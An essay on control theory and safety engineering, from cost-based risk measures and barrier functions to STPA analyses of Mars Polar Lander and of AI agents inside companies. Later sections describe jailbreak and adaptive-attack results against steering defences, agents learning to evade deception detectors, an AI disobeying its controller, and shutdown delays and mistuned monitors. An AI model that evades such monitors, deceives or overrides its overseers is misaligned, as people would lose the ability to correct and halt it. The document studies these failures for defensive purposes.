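Kalman's optimal controller minimises the average cost, so a rare disaster counts only in proportion to its probability. A robust controller is designed for the worst plant in its set, however unlikely that plant is. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (Wang and Chapman, 2021), a history of the subject, calls the first approach risk-neutral and the second worst-case, and describes a range of risk-averse methods in between. It uses the International Organization for Standardization's definition of risk, the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which means that someone has to state the objectives before anyone can measure the risk.

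Control theorists could write risk into a controller by adding it to the cost function or by setting a limit that the controller must stay within. A familiar example of a controller with such a limit is *adaptive cruise control*, which holds a car at a set speed but slows it behind a slower car.

### Risk in the cost

In 1972 Howard and Matheson studied a cost of this kind for Markov decision processes with finitely many states. Jacobson followed in 1973 with linear plants, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, as Chapman (2021) recounts in *Classical Risk-Averse Control for a Finite-Horizon Borel Model*. Their controllers minimise

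score = (1/θ) ln E[exp(θC)],

where C is the total cost, E is the average over everything that might happen, and θ sets the aversion to risk. The exponential makes large costs count out of proportion to their size, and the logarithm turns the result back into units of cost. When θ times the variance of C is small, the score is roughly the mean plus θ/2 times the variance.

Suppose an operator can either accept a certain cost of 10 or take a 5% chance of a cost of 150, with no cost otherwise. The expected costs are 10 and 7.5, so a risk-neutral controller takes the gamble. With θ = 0.02, the exponential of θC is about 20.1 if the loss occurs and 1 if it doesn't. The average is 0.05 × 20.1 + 0.95 × 1 ≈ 1.95, and its logarithm divided by 0.02 is about 33.5. The certain cost still scores 10, so a controller using this measure chooses the certain cost.

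| θ | Score of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | 2.4 | gamble |
| close to 0 | 7.5 | gamble |
| 0.004 | 10.1 | pay 10, by a small margin |
| 0.02 | 33.5 | pay 10 |
| 0.1 | 120 | pay 10 |

A negative θ describes a risk-seeking controller, and as θ grows the score approaches the worst case, 150. The variance rule of thumb gives only 18.2 at θ = 0.02 because θ times the variance is about 21, which is far from small. The theory doesn't determine θ, just as Kalman's theory didn't determine the weights on error and effort.

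Jacobson connected his problem with games against an opponent. Suppose a controller plans for an error e, a random gust w with variance 1 adds to it, and the cost is (e + w)². The bell curve is itself an exponential of −w²/2, and from this one can show that, apart from a constant, the score equals

the largest value, over all w, of (e + w)² − w²/(2θ).

The effect is as if an opponent chose the gust w and incurred a penalty of w²/(2θ). With θ = 0.25 the score is 2e² plus a constant, so the controller gives squared error twice the weight. Once θ reaches 0.5, the penalty is too small to limit the opponent's choice of gust, and the score is infinite whatever the controller does. A designer who wants more caution can therefore raise θ only while it stays below 0.5.

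Other measures of risk depend only on the bad end of the distribution. *Value-at-risk* at the 5% level is the lowest cost that the operator has at least a 95% chance of not exceeding. It is zero for the gamble above, so it misses the possible loss of 150. *Conditional value-at-risk* is the average cost in the worst 5% of cases, which is 150 here. All these measures are calculated from C, so none of them can account for a harm that the designer left out of it.

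### A limit on the average

A designer may not know how to compare an accident with a late delivery. In a *constrained Markov decision process*, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, the designer avoids the comparison by using two separate scores. The controller maximises one score while keeping the expected value of the other below a limit.

Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 on a fast route with a 5% chance of damage, and 6 on a slow route with a 1% chance. The designer allows damage on at most 2% of trips. The best policy picks the fast route at random a quarter of the time, which reaches that limit (0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%) and earns an average of 7 per trip.

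A penalty of 100 for each case of damage leads to the same point. The fast route is then worth 10 − 5 = 5 and the slow one 6 − 1 = 5, so the two are equally good. A limit on an average is thus equivalent to a penalty whose size the algorithm works out. In reinforcement learning, where the probabilities are unknown to the machine, a common method raises the penalty while damage exceeds the limit and lowers it afterwards. The machine may therefore break the limit many times before the method finds the right penalty.

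According to Wang and Chapman, risk measures reached machine learning in 1994, when Heger introduced several, including expected utility and a mean-variance score. Research on *safe reinforcement learning* has since used both risk measures and constraints. But a limit on the average allows individual disasters. One trip in four still carries a 5% chance of damage, which may be acceptable if the damage is a dented parcel but unacceptable in a car with passengers.

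### When it is already too late

A stricter limit would forbid the failure altogether, so the controller would have to know how early it must act. For example, suppose a car is travelling at 25 m/s, 50 m behind a stationary lorry, with no room to steer around it. If the car can brake at no more than 5 m/s², it needs 25²/(2 × 5) = 62.5 m to stop, so it will hit the lorry at about 11 m/s even if it brakes fully from now on.

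*Reachability analysis* finds all such states. In 2005 Ian Mitchell, Alexandre Bayen and Claire Tomlin published a method for computing them when another party, such as a second vehicle, may do the most harmful thing possible. In the version for a single controller that Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) use in *From Refusal to Recovery*, each state has the value

V = the highest achievable value of (the smallest safety margin at any future time).

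If V is negative, failure is unavoidable. For the car, the margin is the distance left between it and the lorry, and V is 50 − 62.5 = −12.5 m. A computer can calculate V by working backwards, as Bellman did with costs, but keeping the smallest margin instead of adding up the costs.

The difficulty is that the number of values grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 grid points for each variable, a problem with two variables needs 10,000 values and one with six needs a trillion.

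### The cruise-control rule

A *control barrier function* avoids this computation. The designer writes a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary, and restricts how fast h may fall. Aaron Ames, Jessy Grizzle and Paulo Tabuada applied the idea to cruise control in 2014. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) extended the work.

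Their safety condition comes from a drivers' rule of thumb, that the gap in metres should be at least half the speedometer reading in kilometres per hour. A speed of v metres per second is 3.6v kilometres per hour, so the gap D must be at least 1.8v, and

h = D − 1.8v.

Suppose the gap is 50 m, the car is doing 25 m/s and the car ahead holds a steady 20 m/s. Then h = 50 − 45 = 5. The gap shrinks by 5 m each second, and if the car accelerates at a, its required gap grows by 1.8a each second. If h may fall no faster than 0.5h per second,

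−5 − 1.8a ≥ −2.5,

so a must be −1.4 or lower. The car must brake at about 1.4 m/s² or more. At the same two speeds, other gaps give other limits:

| Gap | h | Fastest permitted fall in h, per second | What the car may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 15 | 7.5 | accelerate at up to 1.4 m/s² |
| 55 m | 10 | 5 | hold its speed |
| 50 m | 5 | 2.5 | brake at 1.4 m/s² or more |
| 45 m | 0 | 0 | brake at 2.8 m/s² or more |

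Under this rule, h shrinks no faster than e^(−0.5t), which never reaches zero, so h never reaches zero either. Earlier versions of the method didn't let h fall at all. They would have required a car 500 m behind a slightly slower one to brake immediately at 2.8 m/s², which drivers would not tolerate.

The controller treats the driver's set speed as a soft constraint, which it may relax for a penalty, and the distance to the car ahead as a hard one. Many times a second, it computes the wheel force that best tracks the set speed while satisfying the distance constraint. In one simulation by Ames and colleagues, the set speed was 22 m/s and the car started at 18 m/s, 150 m behind another car travelling at 10 m/s. It reached its set speed while the road was clear and later settled to the speed of the car ahead. But it also braked and accelerated harder than passengers find comfortable, because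 nothing limited the wheel force.

Limiting the force makes the safe set smaller. Suppose the car ahead is travelling at 5 m/s. At a gap of 45 m, h is zero and the rule requires braking at 20/1.8 ≈ 11 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver. A car limited to braking at 3 m/s² needs an initial gap of about 81 m to keep h from going negative. Ames and colleagues therefore derived new functions that account for the braking limits of both cars. In effect, they solved the reachability problem by hand, which is feasible for two cars in a straight line. Later work, such as *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems* (2020), allows for braking limits that change over time.

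### Guarding a controller that nobody has analysed

The proof for the barrier rule doesn't depend on how the car's controller chose the acceleration, so a designer can use the rule in a *safety filter* between any controller and the machine. The filter passes on actions that satisfy the rule and replaces any other action with the nearest one that does. The controller can be a policy learned through reinforcement learning, or a *language model*, a neural network trained to predict text. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) describes filters that override a language model's commands before they reach the motors. It also notes that a designer who lets a language model set a controller's parameters loses the formal guarantees of the classical design.

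Pandya and colleagues tried to learn the filter as well. Their guardrail, ReGuard, is a small language model that takes a text description of the situation as input. It learns to estimate V by reinforcement learning in a simulator, and learns a recovery action to use when V is too low. In the main test, it steered a simulated vehicle among obstacles by choosing left, right or straight on.

| Who chose the recovery actions | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
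|---|---|---|
| Guardrail with access to the simulator's true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard, reading text | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another language model's verdicts | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning, no training for the task | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, no training for the task | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The comparison with the general-purpose models is a little unfair, since ReGuard had trained on this task and GPT-5 had almost no time to reason. The gap between the second and third rows is more informative, and suggests that a guardrail learns more from what happens after a move than from another model's assessment of it. Even so, a failure rate of nearly 19% is far from a guarantee. ReGuard's predictions were also too optimistic, and it detected only 56% of the moves from which its own recovery would fail.

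A second experiment used a guardrail that looked one step ahead and stopped the simulation when it detected danger. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because the vehicle can't crash once the simulation stops. The vehicle reached its goal no more often than it did without the guardrail. Adding a recovery policy hardly helped, because the guardrail detected danger only when a crash was already unavoidable.

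In a shopping test, an agent could remove up to five items from a cart to bring the total below $50. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts, as did GPT-4o without any special training. The small model that ReGuard started from succeeded with five. Eight carts are too few to rank the systems.

### Barrier functions for text

Other researchers apply barrier functions to the text a language model writes. *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (2025) compares harmful text to an obstacle and the sequence of *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time, to a vehicle's path. Tabuada, who co-wrote the cruise-control work, also studied this problem with Silvestre and Abella. Their paper *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (2025) treats the tokens as the state of a continuous system and proves that a designer can turn any function that meets mild assumptions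 into a barrier function by controlling only the first token. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) calls this the key result when the function is a toxicity classifier, a program that scores how offensive a text is.

The theorem is about whether a designer can enforce h, whatever h measures. If someone reversed the sign of the classifier, the same mathematics would presumably keep the text toxic, much as Samuel's program would have learned to give its pieces away with a reversed sign in its scoring.

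*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) adds a buffer that keeps the text a fixed distance from the toxicity threshold. Its model treats the layers of the network as continuous time and leaves out the random choice of tokens. The paper states that its guarantees apply to this model and the toxicity score, not to a language model in use. The buffer can allow for some error in the score. If the filter uses a smooth copy of the classifier that is never off by more than 0.04, a margin of 0.1 on the copy leaves at least 0.06 on the original. Nobody can state a comparable figure for the difference between the classifier and what people mean by "toxic".

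Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) measured how much this can matter. Their method, *BarrierSteer*, learns h from examples of a model's internal activity during safe and unsafe answers, and steers that activity back when h falls below zero. They tested it with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a model trained to refuse. On Ministral-8B, nine known attack methods succeeded 51% of the time without the defence and less than 1% with it. The success rate of an adaptive attack, which searches for weaknesses in the defended model, fell from 74% to 20%. On Gemma-2-9B, the success rate fell from 19.5% to zero for the known attacks, but only from 70% to 53% for the adaptive attack.

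The training examples had also come from the nine methods, though for different harmful requests. None had come from the adaptive attack, which looks for places where the learned h is wrong. Tran and colleagues accept that their guarantee depends on h capturing the intended property, and the results on Gemma suggest that it often doesn't when an attacker is looking for its errors.

Stronger steering blocks more attacks but makes the model less useful, a trade-off that a control engineer would expect. On the small model Qwen2-1.5B, raising the steering strength from 0.01 to 1 cut the success rate of the adaptive attack from 25% to 3%. It also raised refusals of harmless requests from 29% to 77% and lowered a general-knowledge score from 56% to 38%. Tran and colleagues say that the standard setting preserves the model's usefulness, and most of their results support this. But this model's score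 for school mathematics fell from 25% to 13% even with the weakest steering.

### Why "do not deceive" is hard to write as h

The barrier guarantee holds if the designer knows the dynamics well enough and has chosen the right safe set. The first condition fails when the model is too inaccurate. If the brakes in the cruise-control example deliver half the commanded force, h drops below zero after about two seconds, although the gap is never more than about 2 m shorter than the rule requires.

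The second condition is harder to check, because the mathematics is the same for a good safe set and a bad one. The rule D ≥ 1.8v does not account for ice or for the car behind, so a controller can satisfy it and still cause a rear-end collision by braking. The designer chose h and the car cannot change it, so a mistake in h remains until a person notices it.

When the requirement is "keep your distance", people can at least see such mistakes, because radar measures the gap, the speedometer measures the speed, and everyone can agree on what a gap of 30 m is. Even a language model can write the barrier function here. In *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025), models produced barrier functions of many different forms for one lane-keeping requirement, and the simulated car behaved the same with all of them.

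Deception has no such measurements. Suppose a seller thinks a machine has an 80% chance of breaking within a year, and after their conversation the buyer thinks it is 10%. One might try

h = 0.2 − |seller's belief − buyer's belief|,

which gives −0.5 here. To compute it, the filter would need both beliefs, and no instrument reads either. It would also need the dynamics, that is, how each possible sentence would change the buyer's mind. And the formula is wrong even with perfect measurements. If the seller gives an honest warning and the buyer ignores it, h is just as negative. If the seller says truthfully that a mechanic inspected the machine last week, and leaves out that it failed, every word passes a check for accuracy. A better definition would have to refer to what the seller was trying to bring about, which is harder still to measure.

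Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) give a more general reason for doubt in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*. Control theory's safety methods start from explicit equations for the plant, while a system trained on data contains its rules only implicitly, so the methods don't transfer directly. Ullrich and colleagues want to redefine stability and robustness for such systems.

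In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) replies that engineers should use control theory even where a property is uncertain or hard to formalise. Control theorists already have models that assign a probability to each possible hidden state, and models of games between parties who know different things. Perrier proposes using both to analyse deception, and accepts bounds that hold with high probability in place of absolute ones.

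Such a bound could be useful even without a perfect definition of h. Suppose 1% of an agent's statements are deceptive, and a detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the honest ones. Then only about 0.1% of the statements it lets through are deceptive. But someone has to measure the detector's error rates on statements whose honesty they already know, and those rates may stop applying if the agent learns which statements get through and shifts towards deceptions the detector misses.

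Pandya and colleagues place the limit on outcomes instead of words. A budget of $50 is as easy to write down as a gap of 45 m. However, their third experiment shows that an outcome limit can ignore whether advice is true. ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a simulated driver, played by another language model, which in one version responded only to urgent warnings. This driver succeeded 53% of the time with ReGuard's advice and 43% with the untrained model's. In one example, ReGuard stressed the danger of an obstacle and put the safe action in capital letters. The obstacle was real, but the safety margin measured only the distance to obstacles and the edge of the road, so an invented danger that led to the same steering would have scored just as well.

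## Safety engineering: the loss of Mars Polar Lander

A barrier function guards against a danger that its designer has already found and written down. Safety engineers find dangers by starting from an accident they want to prevent and working back to whatever could cause it. In the 1960s they looked mainly for parts that might break. The loss of the spacecraft Mars Polar Lander in 1999 is hard to explain that way, because every part probably worked.

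### Fault trees for a missile

The US Air Force kept its Minuteman missiles ready to launch at all times, so it needed to know how likely an accidental launch was. It could not wait for enough accidents to calculate a rate. Bell Laboratories supplied a method for deriving the rate from the failure rates of parts, which engineers could measure. Ericson (1999) credits the method to H. Watson, working with A. Mearns, and dates it to about 1961. Boeing, which applied the method to Minuteman, gives 1962 in a manual.

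To build a *fault tree*, an analyst writes the unwanted event at the top, asks what could cause it, and then asks the same about each cause. The branches end at events with known probabilities, such as the failure of a relay. Branches are joined by either an OR gate, where any one of the lower events is enough to cause the upper one, or an AND gate, where all of them must happen.

Suppose a missile's motor can ignite by accident only if a stray signal reaches it AND a safety lock is open. The stray signal can come from a damaged cable OR a faulty relay. In any year the cable has a 0.1% chance of causing the signal, the relay has a 0.2% chance, and the lock has a 0.05% chance of being open. If the failures are independent,

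chance of a stray signal = 1 − (0.999 × 0.998) ≈ 0.003

chance of ignition = 0.003 × 0.0005 = 0.0000015.

With a thousand missiles, that is about one accidental ignition every 670 years. The engineer can also use the tree to decide where to spend money. Halving the relay's failure rate lowers the risk by a third, while adding a second independent lock divides it by 2,000.

The weak point is the assumption that the failures are independent. Suppose a flood in the silo could both damage the cable and open the lock, with a chance of one in 100,000 a year. Including the flood makes the total risk almost eight times as high. The multiplication under the AND gate doesn't account for a shared cause like this, so the analyst has to think of it.

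Fault trees spread from missiles to nuclear power, aerospace and chemical plants, according to IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis*, and many safety standards now require them. Ruijters and Stoelinga's *Fault tree analysis* (2015) still calls the technique very prominent.

### Forty metres above Mars

Mars Polar Lander was due to land near the planet's south pole on 3 December 1999. It broke contact as planned before entering the atmosphere, and nobody heard from it again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA, appointed a board to investigate, which published its findings the following March in *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander and Deep Space 2 Missions* (2000).

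Each of the lander's three legs carried a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. When a sensor signalled a touchdown, the software was to stop the descent engines at once, because engines still firing on the ground could tip the lander over. The legs were folded during the journey and sprang open while the lander hung from its parachute. In tests on Earth, this movement often made the sensors signal a touchdown.

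The software recorded a touchdown if one sensor signalled it in two consecutive readings, which would filter out very brief glitches. The false signals usually lasted long enough to pass this test. The software stored the result but did not act on it until the radar showed a height of 40 metres, when it would have stopped the engines.

The lander would have been falling at about 13 m/s. Gravity on Mars adds 3.7 m/s every second, so it would have hit the ground at

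√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 m/s,

a little over two seconds later. Its legs could absorb a landing at 2.4 m/s, and this impact had about 80 times as much energy. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA’s Mars Missions* gave readers the same figures as 130 feet and 50 miles an hour.

This is only the probable cause. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* records that the board called the evidence for it compelling but had no flight data to confirm it. The board considered six other explanations plausible, among them a landing site the lander could not have survived and a heat shield damaged by a tiny meteoroid. The tests on Earth show that the software would almost certainly have destroyed the lander if it descended to 40 metres, but they can't show that it got that far.

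### No broken part to find

If the board was right, no part was broken. The sensors responded to a real movement of the legs, and the engines stopped when the software commanded it. A spare computer running the same program would also have stopped them.

The press blamed the code, as in Route Fifty's *Line of missing code doomed Mars spacecraft* (2000), and one line that cleared the stored value at 40 metres would indeed have removed the danger. The board also said that the software was intended to ignore early touchdown signals and failed to do so. Whether it "behaved as designed" therefore depends on which document counts as the design. The requirements for the whole spacecraft said not to use the sensor data until shortly before landing, but the more detailed requirements that the programmers worked from did not mention that the legs could produce false signals. Code could meet the detailed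 requirements and still violate the purpose of the spacecraft requirements, and testing it against the detailed ones would not have revealed the problem.

The sensors also show how a designer can make a machine more reliable but less safe. Any one of the three can stop the engines, so if each has a 1% chance of missing a real landing, the chance that all three miss it is one in a million. But the same arrangement means that a false signal from any one leg can stop the engines in the air. If each leg has a 50% chance of producing a false signal that lasts long enough to do this, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%.

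An analyst could have included this accident in a fault tree. Ericson says that fault trees can cover software, people, procedures and timing as well as hardware, and "leg movement mistaken for touchdown" would fit under an OR gate. But the analyst would have to think of it first, and would not get the idea from a list of parts and their failure rates.

### Drift towards the boundary

Space programmes have reviews and tests to catch ordinary mistakes such as a forgotten line of code. The engineers ran a test in which the legs opened, but they had wired the touchdown sensors incorrectly, so the false signals never reached the software. After correcting the wiring, they repeated the landing part of the test but did not open the legs again.

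A second panel, led by the former Lockheed Martin executive Tom Young, reviewed NASA's management of its recent missions. The aviation journalist Graham Warwick reported that the panel found the lander and its sister craft, Mars Climate Orbiter, were underfunded by about 30% from the start. NASA had lost the orbiter ten weeks before the lander because of a mix-up between English and metric units. Both missions had inexperienced managers and too little margin, unlike two successful missions launched in 1996. In a NASA release carried by SpaceNews, Young said that "just one mistake can be catastrophic" and that experienced oversight, sufficient testing and independent analysis can prevent mistakes.

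Two years before the accident, the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen had described how organisations get into this position. He pictured an organisation moving within three boundaries. Crossing the first means bankruptcy, crossing the second means more work than staff can bear, and crossing the third means accidents. Managers push the organisation away from the first boundary by cutting costs, and staff push it away from the second by finding easier ways to work. Both tend to move it towards the third. People notice a budget overrun or an exhausting week at once, but they may get no sign that they are close to an accident.

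Safety measures can hide the movement. Suppose a company makes twelve serious errors a year, and three independent checks each catch 90% of them. One error in a thousand gets past all three, so the company can expect an accident about once in 80 years. If staff get busy and each check catches only 70%, 27 errors in a thousand get through, and the company can expect an accident about every three years. It still has a roughly even chance of going two years without one, and its managers could easily take that as proof that the old checks were excessive.

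*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) quotes Rasmussen's conclusion that defences tend to degenerate "when pressure toward cost-effectiveness is dominating", so that investigators often find an accident that was "waiting for its release". Rasmussen considered this degeneration predictable and therefore manageable. In control terms, the organisation is a plant with quick feedback about cost and slow feedback about safety, and it can drift past a limit unnoticed, as the gain of an adaptive controller can.

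The Mars missions only partly fit Rasmussen's picture. The lander's budget was too small from the outset, so it did not drift into underfunding. A slow drift is easier to see across the whole programme, in which NASA succeeded with two missions and then attempted others with thinner margins. Deep Space 1, a technology test launched in 1998, also had an inexperienced manager and inadequate margins. According to Warwick, senior JPL managers stepped in, reduced what the mission had to do and delayed the launch, and the mission succeeded. Managers can evidently move a project away from the boundary if they notice how close it is. But Rasmussen's picture gives no way to measure that distance, and it is much easier to say that an organisation was near the boundary after it has had an accident.

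### Accidents as failures of control

In 2004, Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, turned these ideas into a general model of accidents called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, accidents happen when a system's controllers fail to enforce a *safety constraint*, a condition that the system must maintain to avoid a loss. A broken part can cause this failure, but so can a misleading signal, a missing requirement, or two controllers that each leave a task to the other.

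Dobbe lists four things a controller needs in this model: a goal, including the constraints it must enforce; a way to affect the plant; a way to observe the plant's state; and a model of the plant, which Leveson calls a *process model*. The lander's software had a goal and could stop the engines. Its process model included a single stored value for whether the lander had touched down, and that value was wrong from the moment the legs opened. Leveson thinks many accidents happen this way, when a controller's model no longer matches what it controls.

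STAMP uses the same terms that describe Watt's governor, but its control loops include people. An engineer who writes requirements is a controller, and so are the manager who approves a test and the official who sets a budget. STAMP also includes the mill owner, whom Maxwell left out, and the regulator above him. The constraints come from outside, from the people who would suffer the loss. A system is in danger when a constraint no longer holds, even if nobody has been hurt yet.

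Unlike cybernetics, STAMP can also describe a regulator that works perfectly towards the wrong goal. The lander's software used one condition for stopping the engines, but the mission required another. STAMP distinguishes the two conditions and treats the difference between them as the cause of the accident. But it does so in words and diagrams, with no equation for how often such differences arise or how harmful they become as the controller gets better at its task.

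### The four steps of STPA

Leveson's method for finding hazards before an accident is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. It has four steps.

Safety engineers define the system's losses and hazards. A *loss* is an outcome that the people concerned refuse to accept, such as the destruction of the lander. A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss under unfavourable conditions. Falling with its engines off is a hazard for the lander, so one constraint is that the engines must not stop before touchdown. Another is that they must stop promptly afterwards.

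The analyst draws the control structure, which shows every controller, the commands it gives and the feedback it receives. On the lander, the software commands the engines and receives readings from the radar and the legs. At a higher level, JPL gives instructions to its contractor, Lockheed Martin, whose engineers pass requirements to the programmers. Test results and reports return as feedback.

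**Identify unsafe control actions.** The analyst goes through the commands one at a time and asks how each could create a hazard. STPA recognises four kinds of unsafe action:

| Kind of unsafe action | Example from the lander |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give a command that the system needs | The lander touches down and the software does not stop the engines |
| The controller gives a command that creates a hazard | The software fires the engines while the lander is still attached to its parachute |
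| The controller gives a command too early, too late or in the wrong order | The software stops the engines at 40 metres |
| The controller ends an action too soon or continues it too long | The engines brake for too long at the start and run short of fuel |

The categories are prompts for the analyst, and one accident can fit several of them. The premature engine shutdown, for example, is also a braking action that ended too soon. The overlap is harmless because it gives the analyst two chances to notice the problem.

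The analyst now looks for loss scenarios by asking why a controller would give each unsafe command. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) sets out four questions for this step. Could the controller act wrongly on correct feedback? Could the feedback be wrong or late? Could a correct command fail to reach the plant? Could the plant respond to it unexpectedly? For the lander, the second question leads to the legs, which signal a landing as they open, and the first leads to the software, which keeps an out-of-date value. Asking the same questions one level up leads to requirements that left out the false signals and a test that could not detect them.

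This demonstration is easy because the answer is now known. An analyst in 1997 would have faced hundreds of commands without knowing which one mattered. STPA would have required the analyst to ask what happens if the engines stop too early. That question might well have led the analyst to the legs, because the leg engineers already had test data on the false signals, but we can only guess whether this would have happened in time.

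### Dobbe's complaint about AI safety

In the 2022 chapter, Dobbe argues that AI research has yet to absorb what safety engineers learned from decades of accidents with automated systems. He presents seven lessons from Leveson's work, the first being that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. One of his cases is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Reporters concentrated on the test driver, who had been looking at her phone. American accident investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and doing too little to counter people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.

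Dobbe returned to the subject in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the *International AI Safety Report* by 96 experts. He objects that the experts define safety as the avoidance of harmful outputs, which makes it a property of a model. He gives two examples of how safety differs from reliability. A government can use perfectly reliable face recognition to persecute people. Weather forecasts are often wrong, yet aviation uses them safely because pilots have live measurements and training for sudden changes. He credits the experts with mentioning system safety but notes that they left it out of their executive summary. He concludes that an AI model cannot be safe in isolation and that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms.

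The loss of the lander strongly supports the first half of this argument, because no test of its software against the programmers' requirements could have shown that the lander was safe. The second half goes too far, because some properties of a model, such as a tendency to disable the software that monitors it, would be dangerous in almost any setting. A developer who measures that tendency in the model alone learns something useful about every system that will contain the model. Dobbe's charge of neglect has also become less true, because several groups have since applied Leveson's methods to AI.

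### STPA inside an AI company

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, analyses an AI research agent that a company uses internally without knowing whether the agent is trustworthy. The loss he considers is the theft of confidential code. He selects one hazard from a list of 18, the agent sending sensitive data outside the company, and works out four unsafe control actions in detail.

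One of the commands is the order to shut the agent down. The responsible team might fail to give it during a leak, give it when there is no leak, give it too late, or keep the agent off longer than necessary. Mylius traces a late order to causes outside the software. The team notices the leak but is under pressure to finish urgent research, and the security staff lack the authority to overrule the research managers. In another of his scenarios, which closely resembles the loss of the lander, the system orders the agent's memory to be cleared, the command fails, and nobody receives a signal that the old contents are still there.

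Mylius says the analysis makes explicit several factors missing from an earlier outline of the safety argument for the same scenario. This is modest evidence for STPA, since the outline was not meant to be complete and no second team spent the same amount of time using a different method. He also cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose removal would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The trial is stronger evidence against the complaint that STPA costs too much than an argument would be, although the claim about prevented incidents is again a judgement made in hindsight.

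Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, aim to be more general. Their table of ways control can fail is meant for any operator of an AI system. They examine one simple structure, in which human controllers supervise a process that contains an AI. They leave out the managers and regulators above the controllers, groups of interacting agents, and systems in which an AI is the controller. They demonstrate the table on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI to look for bomb threats in chat messages.

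Rasmussen would have recognized some of their scenarios, such as a company relaxing its rules because nothing has gone wrong, or refusing to switch off a system it depends on for income. Other scenarios are specific to AI. A developer trains a model on a reward that differs slightly from the intended one, or a model behaves well in tests but differently in use. In one scenario, the AI disobeys its controller because it understands the system's purpose better and obeying would create a hazard.

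Barrett and colleagues say that they do not try to address *alignment*, the problem of giving an AI the goals its designers intend. Their table repeatedly lists misaligned goals as causes without explaining where those goals come from, so it is least informative about the failures that are special to AI. They also leave open whether the framework would apply to systems far more capable than people. They suggest that if no effective control structure is possible for such a system, trying to draw one may at least persuade its designers not to build it.

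### A power to widen without a power to narrow

Carlucci and colleagues study a coding agent inside a generic AI company, which they reconstruct from legislation and several developers' published documents. They use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They combine STPA with two related methods.

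One of these, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, checks whether the description of a planned system is complete. Carlucci and colleagues recorded 21 control relationships, each with a controller, its action, the process it acts on and the feedback it receives. They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The documents describe monitoring and access controls in some detail, but include much less about who decides what those controls should enforce.

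Four actions have no named controller in the published record: maintaining the policy on what the agent may access, assessing catastrophic risk from internal use, pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it falls, and reporting incidents to the regulator. California law requires the risk assessments. It also requires incident reports, within 15 days for most incidents and within 24 hours for imminent threats.

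The paper's most striking finding is that the documents name an executive who may allow a model's temporary use before a full audit is complete but, according to Carlucci and colleagues, no counterpart who may reduce a model's use. Their own table makes this less clear-cut, because another row gives the same executive the power to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. The documents certainly don't name a person who can pause a model already in use and switch to a weaker one, which is a narrower gap but would be the important one in an emergency.

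These are gaps in public documents. Carlucci and colleagues note that a company may well have somebody with the power to pause a model and not say so. They argue that companies should be required to disclose more, because outsiders cannot tell whether such a person exists.

The STPA analysis concentrates on delay, which also made the speed of steam engines swing above and below its target when corrections came late. In one unsafe action, the safety team stops the agent only after it has done damage, because approval is slow or the warning arrives late. The published figures suggest that about 30 minutes pass between the end of an agent's task and a human review. An agent that acted every ten seconds would take 180 more actions in that time.

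The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, looks for harm that arises from ordinary variation when nothing has failed. Using it, Carlucci and colleagues arrive at a version of Rasmussen's drift. Staff grant exceptions to the agent's permissions, remove alarms that never seem to catch anything, and review more code in the same number of hours. Each adjustment is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressures and weaken the safeguards together, so the layers of protection are no longer independent. Another danger arises suddenly when the company installs a more capable model but keeps monitors tuned to the old one. Carlucci and colleagues have no operational data and say they have not confirmed that any of this happens in practice.

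### Two analysts, two answers

Anyone who uses the same gates and failure rates in a fault tree gets the same number. STPA produces no number, and Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which are meant to open judgements to inspection rather than remove them. Mylius answers a similar objection by saying that there is too little data on severe AI accidents for reliable statistics. He is right, but the lack of data is only a reason not to invent probabilities, and he still needs a reason to trust a particular analyst's list of hazards.

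Companies could partly deal with this by using two teams. Suppose one team finds 40 loss scenarios and another finds 30, with 20 in common. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios, so if the teams worked independently, it probably found about half of all scenarios, which would put the total at about 60. Together the teams have found 50, so about ten would remain undiscovered. The true number is likely to be higher, because two teams with the same training tend to overlook the same things. A language model that suggests scenarios to both teams, as one did for Carlucci and colleagues, would make the problem worse.

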